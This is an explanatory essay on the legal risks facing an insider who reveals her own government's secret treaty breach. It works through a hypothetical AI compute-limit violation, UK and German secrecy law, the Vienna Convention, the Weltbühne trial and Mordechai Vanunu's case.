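# Reporting a violation by one's own government when state secrecy law forbids it

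## When a treaty is broken and secrecy law forbids saying so

Many treaties limit what a government may build, store or test. Governments sometimes break them in secret, and the people who know are mostly the chemists, technicians, engineers and intelligence officers doing the work. In many countries, the law that protects ordinary military secrets also covers the violation, so an employee who reports it commits a crime, even if the government had no right to do what it was hiding.

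An informant is an insider who reports a suspected violation by their own government, whoever receives the report. A whistleblower is an informant who acts to expose wrongdoing, whether or not the law protects them. A defector leaves the country and gives what they know to another government. A treaty body is the international organisation that a treaty sets up to check compliance, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A report is a protected disclosure if the law shields the person who made it, which depends on the report's content, who received it and how it was made. A reprisal is any punishment or disadvantage that follows because someone reported, from a lost promotion to a prison sentence.

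In a hypothetical case, an engineer works in a state-run AI programme, meaning AI development that a government carries out, directs or classifies, including work that companies do for it. Her government has agreed by treaty to limit the computation used to train an AI model. She learns that a data centre the government never declared to the treaty body is training a model above the limit. The secrecy statutes under which she could go to prison already exist. No treaty limiting AI development was in force in December 2026, although researchers have drafted several.

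### How a fact becomes a state secret

A state secret is information that a state's law forbids anyone to disclose, on the ground that disclosure would harm the state's security or interests. In some systems, the duty of secrecy begins when an authorised official assigns the information a classification level.

British law reaches further. The espionage offence in the *National Security Act 2023* covers "protected information", which means anything to which access is restricted in any way, or could reasonably be expected to be, to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. A fact can therefore be protected before any official has looked at it, and the engineer could not defend herself by pointing out that nobody had classified the data centre's electricity bill. The barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row point out that Parliament left "safety or interests of the United Kingdom" undefined,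 against the advice of its Joint Committee on Human Rights. The definition applies whether or not the hidden conduct was lawful.

Civil society groups and academic centres drafted the Tshwane Principles of 2013 to limit state secrecy. These non-binding standards would let governments classify information only as long as necessary and never indefinitely. They also call for independent oversight bodies with access to everything they need, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative.

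### Espionage, treason and unauthorised disclosure

These crimes differ mainly in who received the secret, what the person intended, and what harm followed or threatened to follow. Their names are a poor guide because countries use them differently. HKS Student Review's *Whistleblower Protections and International Law* recounts how American courts applied the Espionage Act to Chelsea Manning, who gave military files to the publisher WikiLeaks.

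Espionage in British law requires a link to a foreign power. Where that link exists, section 1 of the *National Security Act 2023* makes it an offence to obtain or disclose protected information for a purpose that the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, is prejudicial to the country's safety or interests. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Prosecutors need not prove that harm resulted, and the offence applies wherever in the world the person acted. Section 3, on helping a foreign intelligence service, is easier to breach because it covers conduct that is merely likely to give such a service material help, if the person ought to have known it. The maximum is 14 years, as it is under section 2, which covers disclosing trade secrets without permission where there is a foreign-power link. Section 2 could well apply to an engineer employed by a contractor, because the details of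 a large training run have commercial value.

Under section 94 of the *German Criminal Code*, whether disclosing a state secret is treason depends heavily on who receives it. The disclosure must always create a risk of serious harm to Germany's external security. If it does, a person who communicates the secret to a foreign power or its intermediary commits treason even without wishing to injure Germany. A person who gives it to anyone else without authority, or publishes it, commits treason only if they act in order to disadvantage Germany or favour a foreign power.

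People can be punished for unauthorised disclosure even if they had no foreign power in mind. Lewik's *Disclosure of state secrets and negligently causing danger* gives an English translation of section 97 of the German criminal code. Under that section, someone who lets an officially guarded state secret reach the public or an unauthorised person, and through negligence endangers the country's external security, faces up to five years in prison or a fine. Section 353b, also on Lewik, covers information that need not be a state secret. Someone under a formal duty of secrecy who passes on such information, and so endangers important public interests, faces up to three years in prison or a fine.

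A good motive gives only limited protection. If the engineer sincerely believes that her country is safer when it keeps its word, she could argue under the British section 1 that her purpose was not prejudicial. But the test includes what she ought reasonably to have known, and the government will say that its interests required silence. Section 1, which carries the life sentence, also lacks the short list of defences found in section 3. One of those defences covers conduct in accordance with an agreement to which the United Kingdom was a party, and it might conceivably help an informant charged under section 3 if a treaty expressly invited reports from individuals.

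### Article 27 and the person who reports

Between states, however, domestic law generally does not excuse breaking a treaty. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the general rules. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Article 27 adds that a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to do so. The one exception, in Article 46, is unrelated to secrecy and applies to a state whose consent to the treaty manifestly violated its own fundamental rules on who may conclude treaties.

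If domestic law were an excuse, a government could escape any treaty by passing a statute. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, had earlier put this rule in a draft declaration that covers obligations from every source, not only treaties, and rules out constitutions as well as ordinary laws as an excuse. A commentary hosted by the African human rights institute IHRDA traces this history.

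This is of limited help to the engineer, because Article 27 applies to "a party", and the parties are states. Her government cannot tell the other parties that its secrecy law excuses a breach or a refusal to give inspectors the answers the treaty requires. It can still prosecute her at home for prompting the inspectors' questions, because Article 27 does not strike down the secrecy statute or give an individual a defence in a national court. Whether a judge may apply the treaty depends on the country's constitution. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law, while in others, including Britain, parliament must first pass an act. Her conviction can therefore be valid under national law even if the data centre clearly breaches international law.

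Plans for societal verification, which checks compliance partly through reports by citizens and insiders, generally assume that the treaty itself obliges governments to protect informants. If it does, a government that prosecuted an informant would commit a further breach and could not use its secrecy law as a defense. She would still need a court, or a government willing to press her case, to get her out of prison.

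Human rights treaties do give individuals rights of their own. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to impart information "regardless of frontiers", though it allows restrictions that are necessary for national security. Curran's *International Human Rights Protections for Whistleblowers* describes a 2017 letter to Israel in which a UN special rapporteur, an independent expert who monitors this right, relied on it. The letter concerned a government employee who faced 30 criminal charges after reporting alleged corruption in the tax authority. The rapporteur wrote that states must protect whistleblowers from, among other things, prosecution for breaking secrecy laws. Such a letter cannot compel a state to comply, and this case involved corruption, about which governments accept more disclosure than they do about weapons.

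### Four places to take a report

The engineer could report the violation to someone inside the state, such as a superior, an inspector or a legislator with the right clearance. If that person may lawfully see the secret, she has made no unauthorised disclosure and her legal risk is at its lowest. But the channel can be very narrow. According to HKS Student Review, the main American whistleblower statute allows classified information to go only to a "properly cleared recipient in Congress". The official who receives the report may also answer to the people who ordered the violation, or be one of them.

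This seems to be a large part of why informants go to outsiders. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) took a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers. Half reported internally at first, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. The cases are mostly American and all well known, which probably inflates the share that went outside, since complaints that an agency quietly fixes rarely become well known. Only a fifth of the cases came from intelligence work.

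A journalist is a riskier recipient, though espionage law may not apply. When the British bill was before parliament, the UK government said that the foreign-power condition required a clear link between the harmful activity and a foreign power's assistance or funding, so legitimate journalism was not at risk. That assurance mainly helps journalists, because an official who leaks can still be charged under the separate Official Secrets Act 1989. Section 353b of the German code similarly exempts journalists from liability for aiding a breach if they only receive, process or publish the material, but it does not exempt the source. Publication also informs every foreign government at once, which makes it easy for a prosecutor to argue that harm was likely.

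A treaty body has the most obvious use for the engineer's information, but her legal position if she goes to one is the hardest to predict. Governments fund it, supply its staff and read its reports, though it is not itself a foreign government. Under a law like the German section 94, it would presumably count as an unauthorised recipient, so whether she committed treason would depend on her intent. A prosecutor might try to show that it acted as an intermediary for one of its members. Some human rights bodies accept complaints from individuals, including the UN Human Rights Committee where the state has accepted an optional protocol. These bodies deal with wrongs done to people, so they might take up her prosecution afterwards, but they have no mandate to inspect a data centre.

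An informant who approaches an international organisation also has to trust many people she will never meet to protect her confidentiality. Curran recounts that staff of the UN human rights office accused it of telling the Chinese government about 13 named rights defenders and dissidents who were expected at UN meetings. The staff also alleged that the office failed to protect them from retaliation for reporting this.

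A foreign government is the most dangerous recipient for the engineer. When the secret goes to one, the German treason section requires no hostile purpose, and the British offences with the longest sentences can apply. A foreign government may also be the recipient most likely to act on the report. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But a foreign government has its own reasons for listening, and the engineer will look like a spy at home whatever she intended. One of the draft AI agreements, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), suggests that states could pay legitimate whistleblowers, but concedes that this may look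 like paying citizens to defect.

### What the engineer may know that satellites and chip counts cannot show

Besides anything she tells them, the other parties to the treaty would have satellite images, data on who bought which chips, and perhaps electricity records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates where each of these fails, measuring data centres by how many H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) would match their computing power. A site equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size, so satellite images will mostly reveal it. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below. Intelligence agencies may do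 better than this open research suggests, but a government that wants to hide a site will also make it harder to find.

Chip counts are also incomplete. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

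How much can a government do with a hidden site? That depends on the limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training runs above totals that range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP, or floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps of which training consists. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ of these per second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40% of that, then 1,000 chips reach the strictest limit in

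$$\frac{10^{24}}{1000 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 29 days. To reach $10^{27}$ the same chips would need some 79 years, and even 100,000 chips would need more than nine months. A strict limit is therefore one that a government could break inside a building that passes for a hotel, while breaking a loose one takes a site that is difficult to conceal.

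Even a clear image of a building does not show whether the chips inside are training a prohibited model or running a permitted one, or who gave the order. The engineer might know all of this from her ordinary work. AI research leaves even less to photograph. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips.

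Some of her colleagues would probably know too. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers credited on well-known models, and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts exclude the crews who build and maintain the data centres. A government can limit how many people know by using a small, vetted and closely watched team, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. It can also divide the work so that each person sees only a part. The engineer might then know the size of the training run but not what her government declared to the treaty body, so she could not be sure that there was a violation to report.

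## The Weltbühne trial and Germany's rule on illegal state secrets

Walter Kreiser had less reason than the engineer to doubt that he had seen a violation. He was an aircraft designer who had worked for a time in a secret military department at Berlin's Johannisthal-Adlershof airfield, according to Brockhaus's *Geheimnisschutz und Transparenz* (2023). Article 198 of the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed after the First World War, barred the country from having any military or naval air force. On 12 March 1929, the Berlin weekly *Die Weltbühne* published Kreiser's article about the department under a pseudonym. In November 1931, the Reichsgericht, then Germany's supreme court, sentenced Kreiser and the editor, Carl von Ossietzky, to 18 months in prison each.

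Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky stayed because he thought he would inconvenience the authorities most as a prisoner. He began his sentence in May 1932. An amnesty freed him that December, but the Nazis arrested him again two months later. He received the Nobel Peace Prize while still their prisoner and died in 1938 from the effects of his detention.

### The duty of loyalty

The Reichsgericht heard the case behind closed doors and let the defence lawyers read the judgment only in the courtroom. Germany's present Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (1992), summarised the judgment six decades later, when Ossietzky's daughter tried to reopen the case. Kreiser had written that Lufthansa's coastal flying division was really a naval unit, and that the army had an equivalent at Adlershof called "Department M". A member of the Reichstag, the German parliament, had been asking questions. The article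 alleged that the defence ministry had moved the department across the airfield and renamed it the Albatros Test Department to avoid having to point out to him that M is also the first letter of "military". Each unit had 30 to 40 aircraft, some of which were at times abroad.

A military expert confirmed under oath that both units were disguised military establishments. The judges convicted the two men over five details: the move, the new name, the comparison with the naval unit, the number of aircraft and their use abroad. They reasoned that foreign intelligence services could now send agents and foreign armies could adjust their plans. They added that even the allegation that Germany was breaking Article 198 might have unwelcome consequences abroad. The judges held that nobody had a right to denounce breaches of international law in public. They said every citizen owed loyalty to his country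 and could press it to obey the law only through the responsible domestic bodies.

The court's argument about harm had some merit. Any army tries to hide how many aircraft it has and where they fly, and readers could have learned of the violation without those details. But the ministry could have denied a vaguer article as just another rumour. Much of the harm the judges feared would also have come from the violation itself, whenever anyone discovered it.

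The instruction to use domestic bodies is much harder to defend. The Reichstag was one of those bodies, and the court found that the move and the new name served as camouflage. The minutes of the Reichstag's budget committee for February 1928 already contained part of the story, and the units had carried on. Three years before the Weltbühne judgment, the same court had faulted two other journalists, Friedrich Küster and Berthold Jacob, for publishing their allegations without first informing the authorities. Their lawyers replied that the defence ministry never answered such reports, according to *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism* (Tscheu, 2026). The ministry's minutes record that the minister, Wilhelm Groener, largely agreed. Under his predecessor the ministry and the troops had worked against each other, and it was never clear who should receive a complaint. The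 court dismissed the lawyers' point as irrelevant because neither journalist had tried to inform the authorities.

The duty of loyalty also conflicted with German law. Ossietzky's daughter pointed to two ordinances of 1926 that made it a crime to build military aircraft or give military flying lessons prohibited by the treaty. The maximum penalty was three months in prison, a sixth of what her father received for writing about it. She complained that the written judgment never mentioned the ordinances. A defence lawyer's shorthand notes suggest that the judges did address the problem aloud, saying that the army's leaders could consider themselves obliged to build an air force for national defence regardless of the law. This reasoning gave the officers a defence of necessity that was not available to the journalists who reported them.

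Many Germans would have agreed with the court. The victors had imposed the treaty, and the other European powers had not disarmed as envisaged in it. By the late 1920s hardly anyone in the main parties seriously opposed secret rearmament. A government that suspected its rivals of cheating on an AI treaty could probably count on similar support, and the engineer who reported that government's own violations would probably face hostility.

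### Four trials and the Foreign Office

Tscheu compared the Weltbühne trial with three earlier trials, using the judgments and the ministries' internal files, and found that for most of the period the Foreign Office influenced the outcome more than the defence ministry did. It had this influence because the general treason section protected "the good of the Reich" without defining it. Since 1884 the Reichsgericht had treated this as a question of fact about foreign policy, on which the Foreign Office was the natural expert. Historians have often attributed the Weltbühne judgment instead to conservative judges who despised the republic and sided with its army.

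The results changed with German diplomacy. In 1922 a special court in Munich sentenced the journalist Felix Fechenbach to five years for telling a foreign news agency about illegal paramilitary groups. Ludwig Ebermayer, the chief Reich prosecutor, took a much milder view that year, when the government's official policy was to fulfil the treaty. He thought that someone who revealed a forbidden arms depot committed treason only if they implied that the authorities favoured or tolerated it. He also thought that prosecuting such people did more damage than their reports, because it suggested that Germany had something to hide. His rule protected people who reported disobedient subordinates, but not anyone who reported the government itself.

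In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations, and the mood changed. That August the Reichsgericht convicted Walter Oehme, who had written about army recruitment and a secret plan for defence units on the eastern border. Tscheu gives his sentence as one year, Brockhaus as one year and five months. The judges called his reports untrue, apparently because the ministries' experts had told them so, but the army and the state of Prussia had made a secret agreement on border units that January. The truth of the reports affected only the length of the sentence.

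Küster and Jacob went on trial in 1928, in a calmer period. Jacob had alleged that many of the eighty soldiers who drowned in a ferry accident during a 1925 exercise were temporary volunteers whom the army had enlisted in breach of the treaty. The court found the allegation false but punishable, since even a false report could give the Allies material against Germany. It sentenced both men to nine months' detention in a fortress, a milder form of custody, but an amnesty spared them from serving it.

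The Foreign Office would have preferred no trials. It worried more about the French and British public than about the Allied governments, which knew of most of the rearmament and tolerated some of it. It therefore asked prosecutors to drop cases or delay them until an amnesty, and in 1925 the ministries suspended every pending case while Germany negotiated the Locarno treaties with its former enemies. When a trial was unavoidable, officials hoped for a conviction for attempted treason, which did not require anyone to admit that the published facts were true. According to Brockhaus, the court repeatedly refused to hear defence evidence that the reports were accurate. Such evidence could have made the defendants guilty of completed treason, a more serious crime than the attempt.

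By 1931 this system had broken down. Gustav Stresemann, the foreign minister most committed to reconciliation, had died two years earlier, and the chancellor now directed foreign policy himself. The Foreign Office sent only a written opinion to the Weltbühne trial, and the judges preferred the defence ministry's view. They convicted Kreiser and Ossietzky of the completed offence. The *New York Evening Post* concluded that the court had in effect confirmed the accusation, an inference Ebermayer had foreseen in 1922.

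Some people at the time claimed that there were more than 600 treason convictions in a single year. Tscheu, relying on an earlier count, finds that the Reichsgericht convicted eleven journalists of treason in total, most of them with communist ties. There were far more investigations, because prosecutors had to open one whenever they received a complaint. Tscheu concludes that the law deterred few people, and notes that pacifist authors openly mocked the prosecutors. Brockhaus thinks the cases were meant to intimidate, since the defence ministry filed many complaints, which left people under threat of prosecution for years. The evidence fits both accounts, because the surviving record comes from authors who kept publishing. An official who read about these cases and decided to say nothing would not appear in any court file.

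Tscheu's correction to the older picture of reactionary judges is convincing as far as it goes. She selected these four trials because the defendants were pacifists and supporters of the republic, and she accepts that the Munich court was biased. Her evidence shows that the Reichsgericht mostly followed the foreign policy of elected governments. This is hardly better for an informant. Replacing biased judges with fairer ones does little to help if the judges still ask the government whether a disclosure harmed the country, because any government that is breaking a treaty will give much the same answer.

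### Why the conviction stands

Ossietzky's daughter applied for a retrial to an appeal court in Berlin, which rejected her application in 1991. The BGH dismissed her appeal in December 1992. German law allows a retrial only on a short list of grounds, which does not include legal error, however serious, unless a judge acted dishonestly. The BGH therefore held that it had no power to consider whether the Reichsgericht had been right about loyalty or about secrets that conceal illegal conduct.

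New facts are one of the grounds for a retrial, and Ossietzky's daughter argued that the French army had already known everything in the article. The BGH wanted proof that foreign governments had known the particular details behind the conviction, and said that general knowledge of German rearmament was not enough. Two historians could not supply this proof. The French intelligence report they relied on was dated 18 March 1929, six days after the article appeared, and the archive in Paris would not open the relevant files.

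She also accused the judges of 1931 of deliberately misapplying the law. The BGH replied that she had raised this too late and that it would have failed anyway. It said the Reichsgericht had long held that a fact could be secret even if it was illegal, and that this was "not completely untenable" by the standards of the time. Brockhaus reports that legal scholars generally consider the verdict indefensible, and some think the judges bent the law on purpose.

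The BGH also noted that no rehabilitation statute covered the case, and cited the one that parliament had passed five weeks earlier for people whom East German courts had wronged. A court may therefore agree that secrecy law has improved and still leave an informant's conviction in place, unless parliament passes an act that clears old convictions.

### Illegal secrets in the present Criminal Code

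West Germany's parliament rewrote the treason provisions in 1968. Under section 93(2) of the *Criminal Code* (1998), facts are not state secrets if they "violate international arms control agreements when kept secret from the treaty partners". Nor are facts that violate the free democratic basic order, roughly the constitution's core of self-government, basic rights and the rule of law. An illegal secret, in this sense, is a fact about unlawful conduct that a state conceals.

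According to the special committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament since 1949, the arms clause covers any limit on armaments that Germany has accepted by treaty, including limits on conventional weapons. The clause does not apply if the treaty partners know of the deviation. The committee was thinking partly of outdated limits that nobody had formally repealed.

If the same article appeared today, the treason provisions would probably not apply to it. In 1931 Ossietzky's lawyers argued that foreign governments already knew about the air units. Today that argument would undermine a claim under section 93(2) that the secret was illegal, so the lawyers would have to choose between that claim and arguing that there was no secret left to protect. If Germany's treaty partners knew of the air force in general but not of its size or location, a court might treat those details as ordinary state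 secrets.

Section 97a withdraws much of the protection from anyone who goes to a foreign government. A person who passes an illegal secret to a foreign power or its intermediary, and so creates a risk of serious harm to Germany's external security, faces the same penalty as a traitor, which is at least one year in prison. In especially serious cases, the sentence ranges from five years to life. A case typically counts as especially serious if the person abused a position of responsibility for guarding secrets, as many insiders would. The Bundestag committee wrote that the section covers only secret and direct communication, so publication falls outside it, whatever the author's purpose.

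The distinction between confidential and public disclosure makes some sense, because a foreign government that learns a secret quietly can exploit it while German voters hear nothing. But it fits treaty violations poorly. The secret is illegal because Germany hid it from its treaty partners, yet a person who tells those partners in confidence faces the penalty for treason, while one who tells them through a newspaper does not.

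Mistakes are a further danger. Normally a person who is unaware of a fact that forms part of an offence lacks the intent to commit it. Section 97b is stricter with someone who discloses a real state secret in the mistaken belief that it is an illegal one. That person is punishable if any one of the following is true:

- the mistake was the person's own fault;
- the person did not intend to prevent the supposed violation;
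- disclosure was not an appropriate way of preventing it.

Disclosure is typically not appropriate unless the person first sought help from a member of the Bundestag. Officials, soldiers and others with a formal duty of secrecy must also have gone to a superior first. The committee wanted to prevent abuse of the new exemption. Brockhaus would repeal section 97b because it treats comparable mistakes unequally and fits poorly with the principle that punishment requires guilt.

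The engineer could easily make such a mistake. She might be right about the data centre but not know that her government had told its partners about it in confidence, in which case her secret would be an ordinary state secret after all.

### Who could safely be told

If the engineer were German, her position under the treason provisions would look roughly like this:

| Recipient | If the secret is illegal under section 93(2) | If it is an ordinary state secret |
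|---|---|---|
| Superior with clearance | No offence | No offence |
| Member of the Bundestag | No offence | No offence |
| Journalist or the public | No offence | Six months to five years under section 95 in the normal case; treason if she meant to harm Germany or help a foreign power |
| Treaty body | Unsettled | Probably section 95, possibly treason |
| Foreign government | Same penalty as treason, under section 97a | Treason |

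The table assumes, for the last three recipients, that disclosure creates a risk of serious harm to Germany's external security, as these offences require.

A member of the Bundestag is the best recipient outside her own chain of command. The committee stated in 1968 that members are not "unauthorised" recipients under the treason provisions, and that the constitution protects what they say in parliament from prosecution. A member who believed her could therefore raise the matter in a public debate, where the treaty partners would hear it. This is probably the safest lawful way to get the information to them, but she would have to find a member willing to embarrass the government over national security.

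Publication carries a risk that the table leaves out, because section 93(2) does not clearly remove liability under section 353b, which also covers lesser secrets. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Neunzehnten Strafrechtsänderungsgesetzes (19. StrÄndG)* (1979), a government bill, proposed punishing only people under a duty of secrecy for disclosing lesser secrets, which leaves an insider like her exposed. Brockhaus argues for applying section 93(2) by analogy to official secrets as well. Without that, much would depend on whether the disclosure endangered important public interests, and the government would surely say that its relations with the treaty partners were such an interest. This part of the Code also has no general public-interest defence that would let a court acquit her because the disclosure did more good than harm.

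Section 97a would apply to a report made to the treaty body's inspectors only if a court saw them as intermediaries of the member governments. The Bundestag committee wrote, in explaining the basic treason offence, that a person can communicate with a foreign power through an innocent messenger. Inspectors who must tell the member governments what they learn seem rather like such messengers. A prosecutor's argument would be stronger if the person reporting knew that the inspectors would pass her report on, and passing on such reports is largely what a treaty body is for.

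### Whether a limit on AI is an arms limitation

The left-hand column of the table applies to the engineer only if her treaty limits armaments. The committee's German term, *Rüstungsbeschränkungen*, means "limits on armaments", and the committee's example was the treaty of the Western European Union, a defence alliance. A cap on training computation would bind commercial laboratories as well as the defence ministry, and most models trained above it would not be weapons. On a plain reading, such a cap resembles a safety rule for a dangerous industry more than an arms limit.

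There are two good arguments on the other side. First, the committee deliberately avoided a list of weapons and tied the clause to whatever limits Germany accepts, so AI is not excluded just because it is new. Second, to use the main treason provisions, a prosecutor would have to show that the training run was a state secret, meaning that its disclosure could seriously harm Germany's security against outside attack. A government that argued this would concede much of the model's military importance. It would not concede that the model is an armament, because the weak points of an electricity grid also matter to national defence and a grid is not an armament.

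A court could also extend section 93(2) by analogy. German criminal law forbids judges to extend an offence this way to the defendant's disadvantage, but they may extend an exemption in the defendant's favour. The outcome would probably depend on the treaty. The engineer would have a strong claim if it restricted models for weapons, cyberattacks or military planning, but a much weaker one if it set a general limit on computation because of the risk of losing control of AI. In the second case, whether she spent years in prison could depend on how a judge understood the word "arms".

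When approving the treaty, the Bundestag could remove this doubt by adding a sentence that extends section 93(2) to limits on AI. The engineer would still face the penalty for treason if she went directly to a treaty partner, unless the Bundestag also amended section 97a.

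## Mordechai Vanunu and Israel's nuclear weapons

The arms clause in Germany's Criminal Code applies only if a government is breaching a treaty it has joined. A similar clause would not have helped Mordechai Vanunu, the technician who revealed Israel's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1986, because the programme did not breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty requires every party except five recognised nuclear powers to give up such weapons, but Israel had not joined it and still has not.

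A 1988 opinion piece supporting Vanunu, The Christian Science Monitor's *Vanunu*, said that Israel's nuclear programme violated international non-proliferation rules and broke assurances Israel had given to the United States and Norway. The first claim is wrong as far as the Non-Proliferation Treaty is concerned, but the second is more plausible. Former American officials said that Israel had called the nuclear site a textile factory when they first asked about it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Peace Group Voices 'Profound Shock' at Vanunu Spy Conviction*.

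### What he told the Sunday Times

Vanunu began work in 1976 at the nuclear research centre near Dimona, in the Negev desert. He said his workplace, Machon 2, had two floors above ground and six below (Glaser and Miller, 2011). Staff there extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and made parts for weapons. Hounam (1986) explained in *Revealed*, the Sunday Times report based on Vanunu's evidence, that Israel had buried the plant under a little-used building, where neither spy satellites nor the inspectors of the 1960s found it.

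In the 1980s Vanunu turned against his government. He opposed the 1982 war in Lebanon and campaigned for equal rights for Arab citizens. The centre's security office questioned him three times in 1984 (Hall, *40 years later*, 2026), but he kept his access. He took about sixty photographs inside the plant on two consecutive nights in September 1985. He resigned the next month and left Israel in January 1986. In Sydney a journalist put him in touch with Peter Hounam of the Sunday Times in London.

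The newspaper feared another hoax because it had recently published diaries of Adolf Hitler that turned out to be fake. Hounam spent two weeks checking Vanunu's information in Sydney before bringing him to London. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, interviewed him to look for scientific flaws and found none. Theodore Taylor, who had designed American bombs, studied the photographs and a transcript and was also convinced, as were several scientists in sensitive British jobs who would not give their names. In response to the newspaper's questions, the Israeli embassy confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona.

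These experts calculated that Israel had assembled between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, about ten times the previous estimate. Vanunu, the report's only witness, vanished before it was ready. In *Mordechai Vanunu*, a later account, Hounam describes a meeting at which senior colleagues wanted to delay or drop the story. He replied that someone had probably kidnapped Vanunu and that this made the story stronger. The editor, Andrew Neil, published it on 5 October 1986.

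### From London to Rome

Israel had known about Vanunu for weeks. On 7 September, two men who said they were officers of Shin Bet, the internal security service, told Vanunu's brother that Vanunu was in Australia talking to a British newspaper. The Sunday Times hid him in the English countryside, but he grew bored and went back to a London hotel.

The Israeli government did not want to seize Vanunu in Britain because it feared damaging relations with Margaret Thatcher's government, according to The Irish Times' *Nuclear whistleblower Vanunu denied permission to leave Israel*. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, instead sent an agent who posed as an American tourist called Cindy. She befriended him and persuaded him to fly to Rome with her on 30 September. Other agents drugged him there and took him to Israel by ship.

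Israel did not admit to holding Vanunu until 9 November, and it would not say how he had arrived. Vanunu revealed this himself by writing the place, date and time of his "hijacking" on his hand and holding it against the window of the van taking him to court. Italy then asked whether Israel had violated its sovereignty. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported that Israel promised "clarifications", though the Italian prime minister, Bettino Craxi, complained that Israel was not helping the investigation.

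Israel broke international law by abducting Vanunu from another country. Amnesty International's *Mordechai Vanunu* (1991) points out that the UN Human Rights Committee has said more than once that such abductions by state agents are arbitrary arrests. The committee's position had no practical effect, because the state that had broken the rule was also holding him. The court even forbade him to tell his judges how he had been caught.

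An informant's safety abroad therefore depends on how important the host country is to the government that wants them back. Britain's importance to Israel protected Vanunu until he boarded the plane. The newspaper could hide him and pay for his hotel, but it could not stop him from travelling or provide police to guard him if he did. The engineer in the state-run AI programme would need that advice and protection before she handed anything over, because her government might find out about her long before the public did.

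The abduction did not stop the disclosure, because Vanunu had already given the newspaper his photographs and weeks of testimony. If he had withheld the important parts until he felt safe, Israel might have suppressed them.

### A trial behind closed doors

Vanunu's trial opened in the Jerusalem District Court in August 1987, closed to press and public. Prosecutors charged him with assisting an enemy in war, a form of treason, and with aggravated espionage, for collecting secret information and for passing it on. The Los Angeles Times' *Note on Hand Told of Israeli Nuclear Worker's Kidnaping* explained that the treason charge was available because Israel was technically still at war with all but one of its Arab neighbours. In March 1988 the judges convicted him on all charges and sentenced him to 18 years, counted from October 1986. The Supreme Court later dismissed his appeal.

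All of these offences depended on intent. Treason required an intent to assist the enemy, and espionage an intent to impair the security of the state. Vanunu said he had acted from conscience, to start a public debate about a subject Israel kept quiet. According to JTA's *High Court Rejects Vanunu's Appeal*, his lawyer, Avigdor Feldman, argued that giving information to a newspaper could not be espionage or treason because Vanunu had not passed it to the enemy. Enemies read newspapers too, but if that were enough, publishing any military secret during a war would be treason, whatever the purpose, and Israel's state of war had no end in sight.

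The judges' reasoning was secret at first. When the Supreme Court rejected Vanunu's appeal, it gave itself 30 days to decide whether to publish any of its reasons. The government released censored extracts from the trial record only in 1999, under threat of legal action.

Amnesty International noted the argument about intent without adopting it. It took no position on whether Vanunu had been right to speak, and it accepted that governments may protect legitimately classified information. It objected instead to Israel holding him in solitary confinement for more than 11 years, until March 1998, which it called cruel, inhuman or degrading.

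Officials said Vanunu was kept in isolation because other prisoners might attack him and because he might disclose more secrets. The courts distinguished between information about the nuclear programme, which Vanunu denied having, and information about his abduction, which Israel treated as a state secret and which he openly promised to reveal. Israel's nuclear weapons did not breach the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the abduction was illegal, so Israel was isolating him partly to conceal its own violation of international law.

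### Restrictions without a new conviction

Vanunu left prison on 21 April 2004, having served almost the entire term. Two days earlier, the government had issued two renewable orders against him. The interior minister barred him from leaving Israel for a year, under emergency regulations from 1948. The head of the army's Home Front Command put him under police supervision for six months, using regulations that the British authorities had issued in 1945. Vanunu could not contact foreigners, enter an embassy or go within 500 metres of a border crossing or airport without permission.

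Vanunu had served his full sentence, so these restrictions were not parole conditions. Human Rights Watch's *Israel* (2004) accepted that he might still owe a duty of secrecy from his old job. It argued that the proper response to a breach was prosecution, and that restricting him beforehand amounted to punishment without trial.

The government's case is clearest in the Supreme Court of Israel's *HCJ 5211/04* (2004), which rejected Vanunu's first petition against the orders. The state said he still knew secrets he had not disclosed and meant to publish them. It had good evidence that he intended to do so, at least while he was in prison. In a 1998 letter he promised to publish everything he knew about Dimona as soon as he was free. In other letters he offered to work for foreign espionage agencies and suggested a million dollars for an exclusive interview or book deal.

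Officials had also searched his cell and found notebooks in which he had reconstructed the plant's equipment and processes from memory, with diagrams. His lawyers said he had been exercising his mind in isolation. The judges did not believe this, partly because he had translated his Hebrew notes into English. They then heard the state's experts without Vanunu or his lawyers in the room, with the lawyers' agreement. The experts said the notebooks contained secrets that nobody had ever published.

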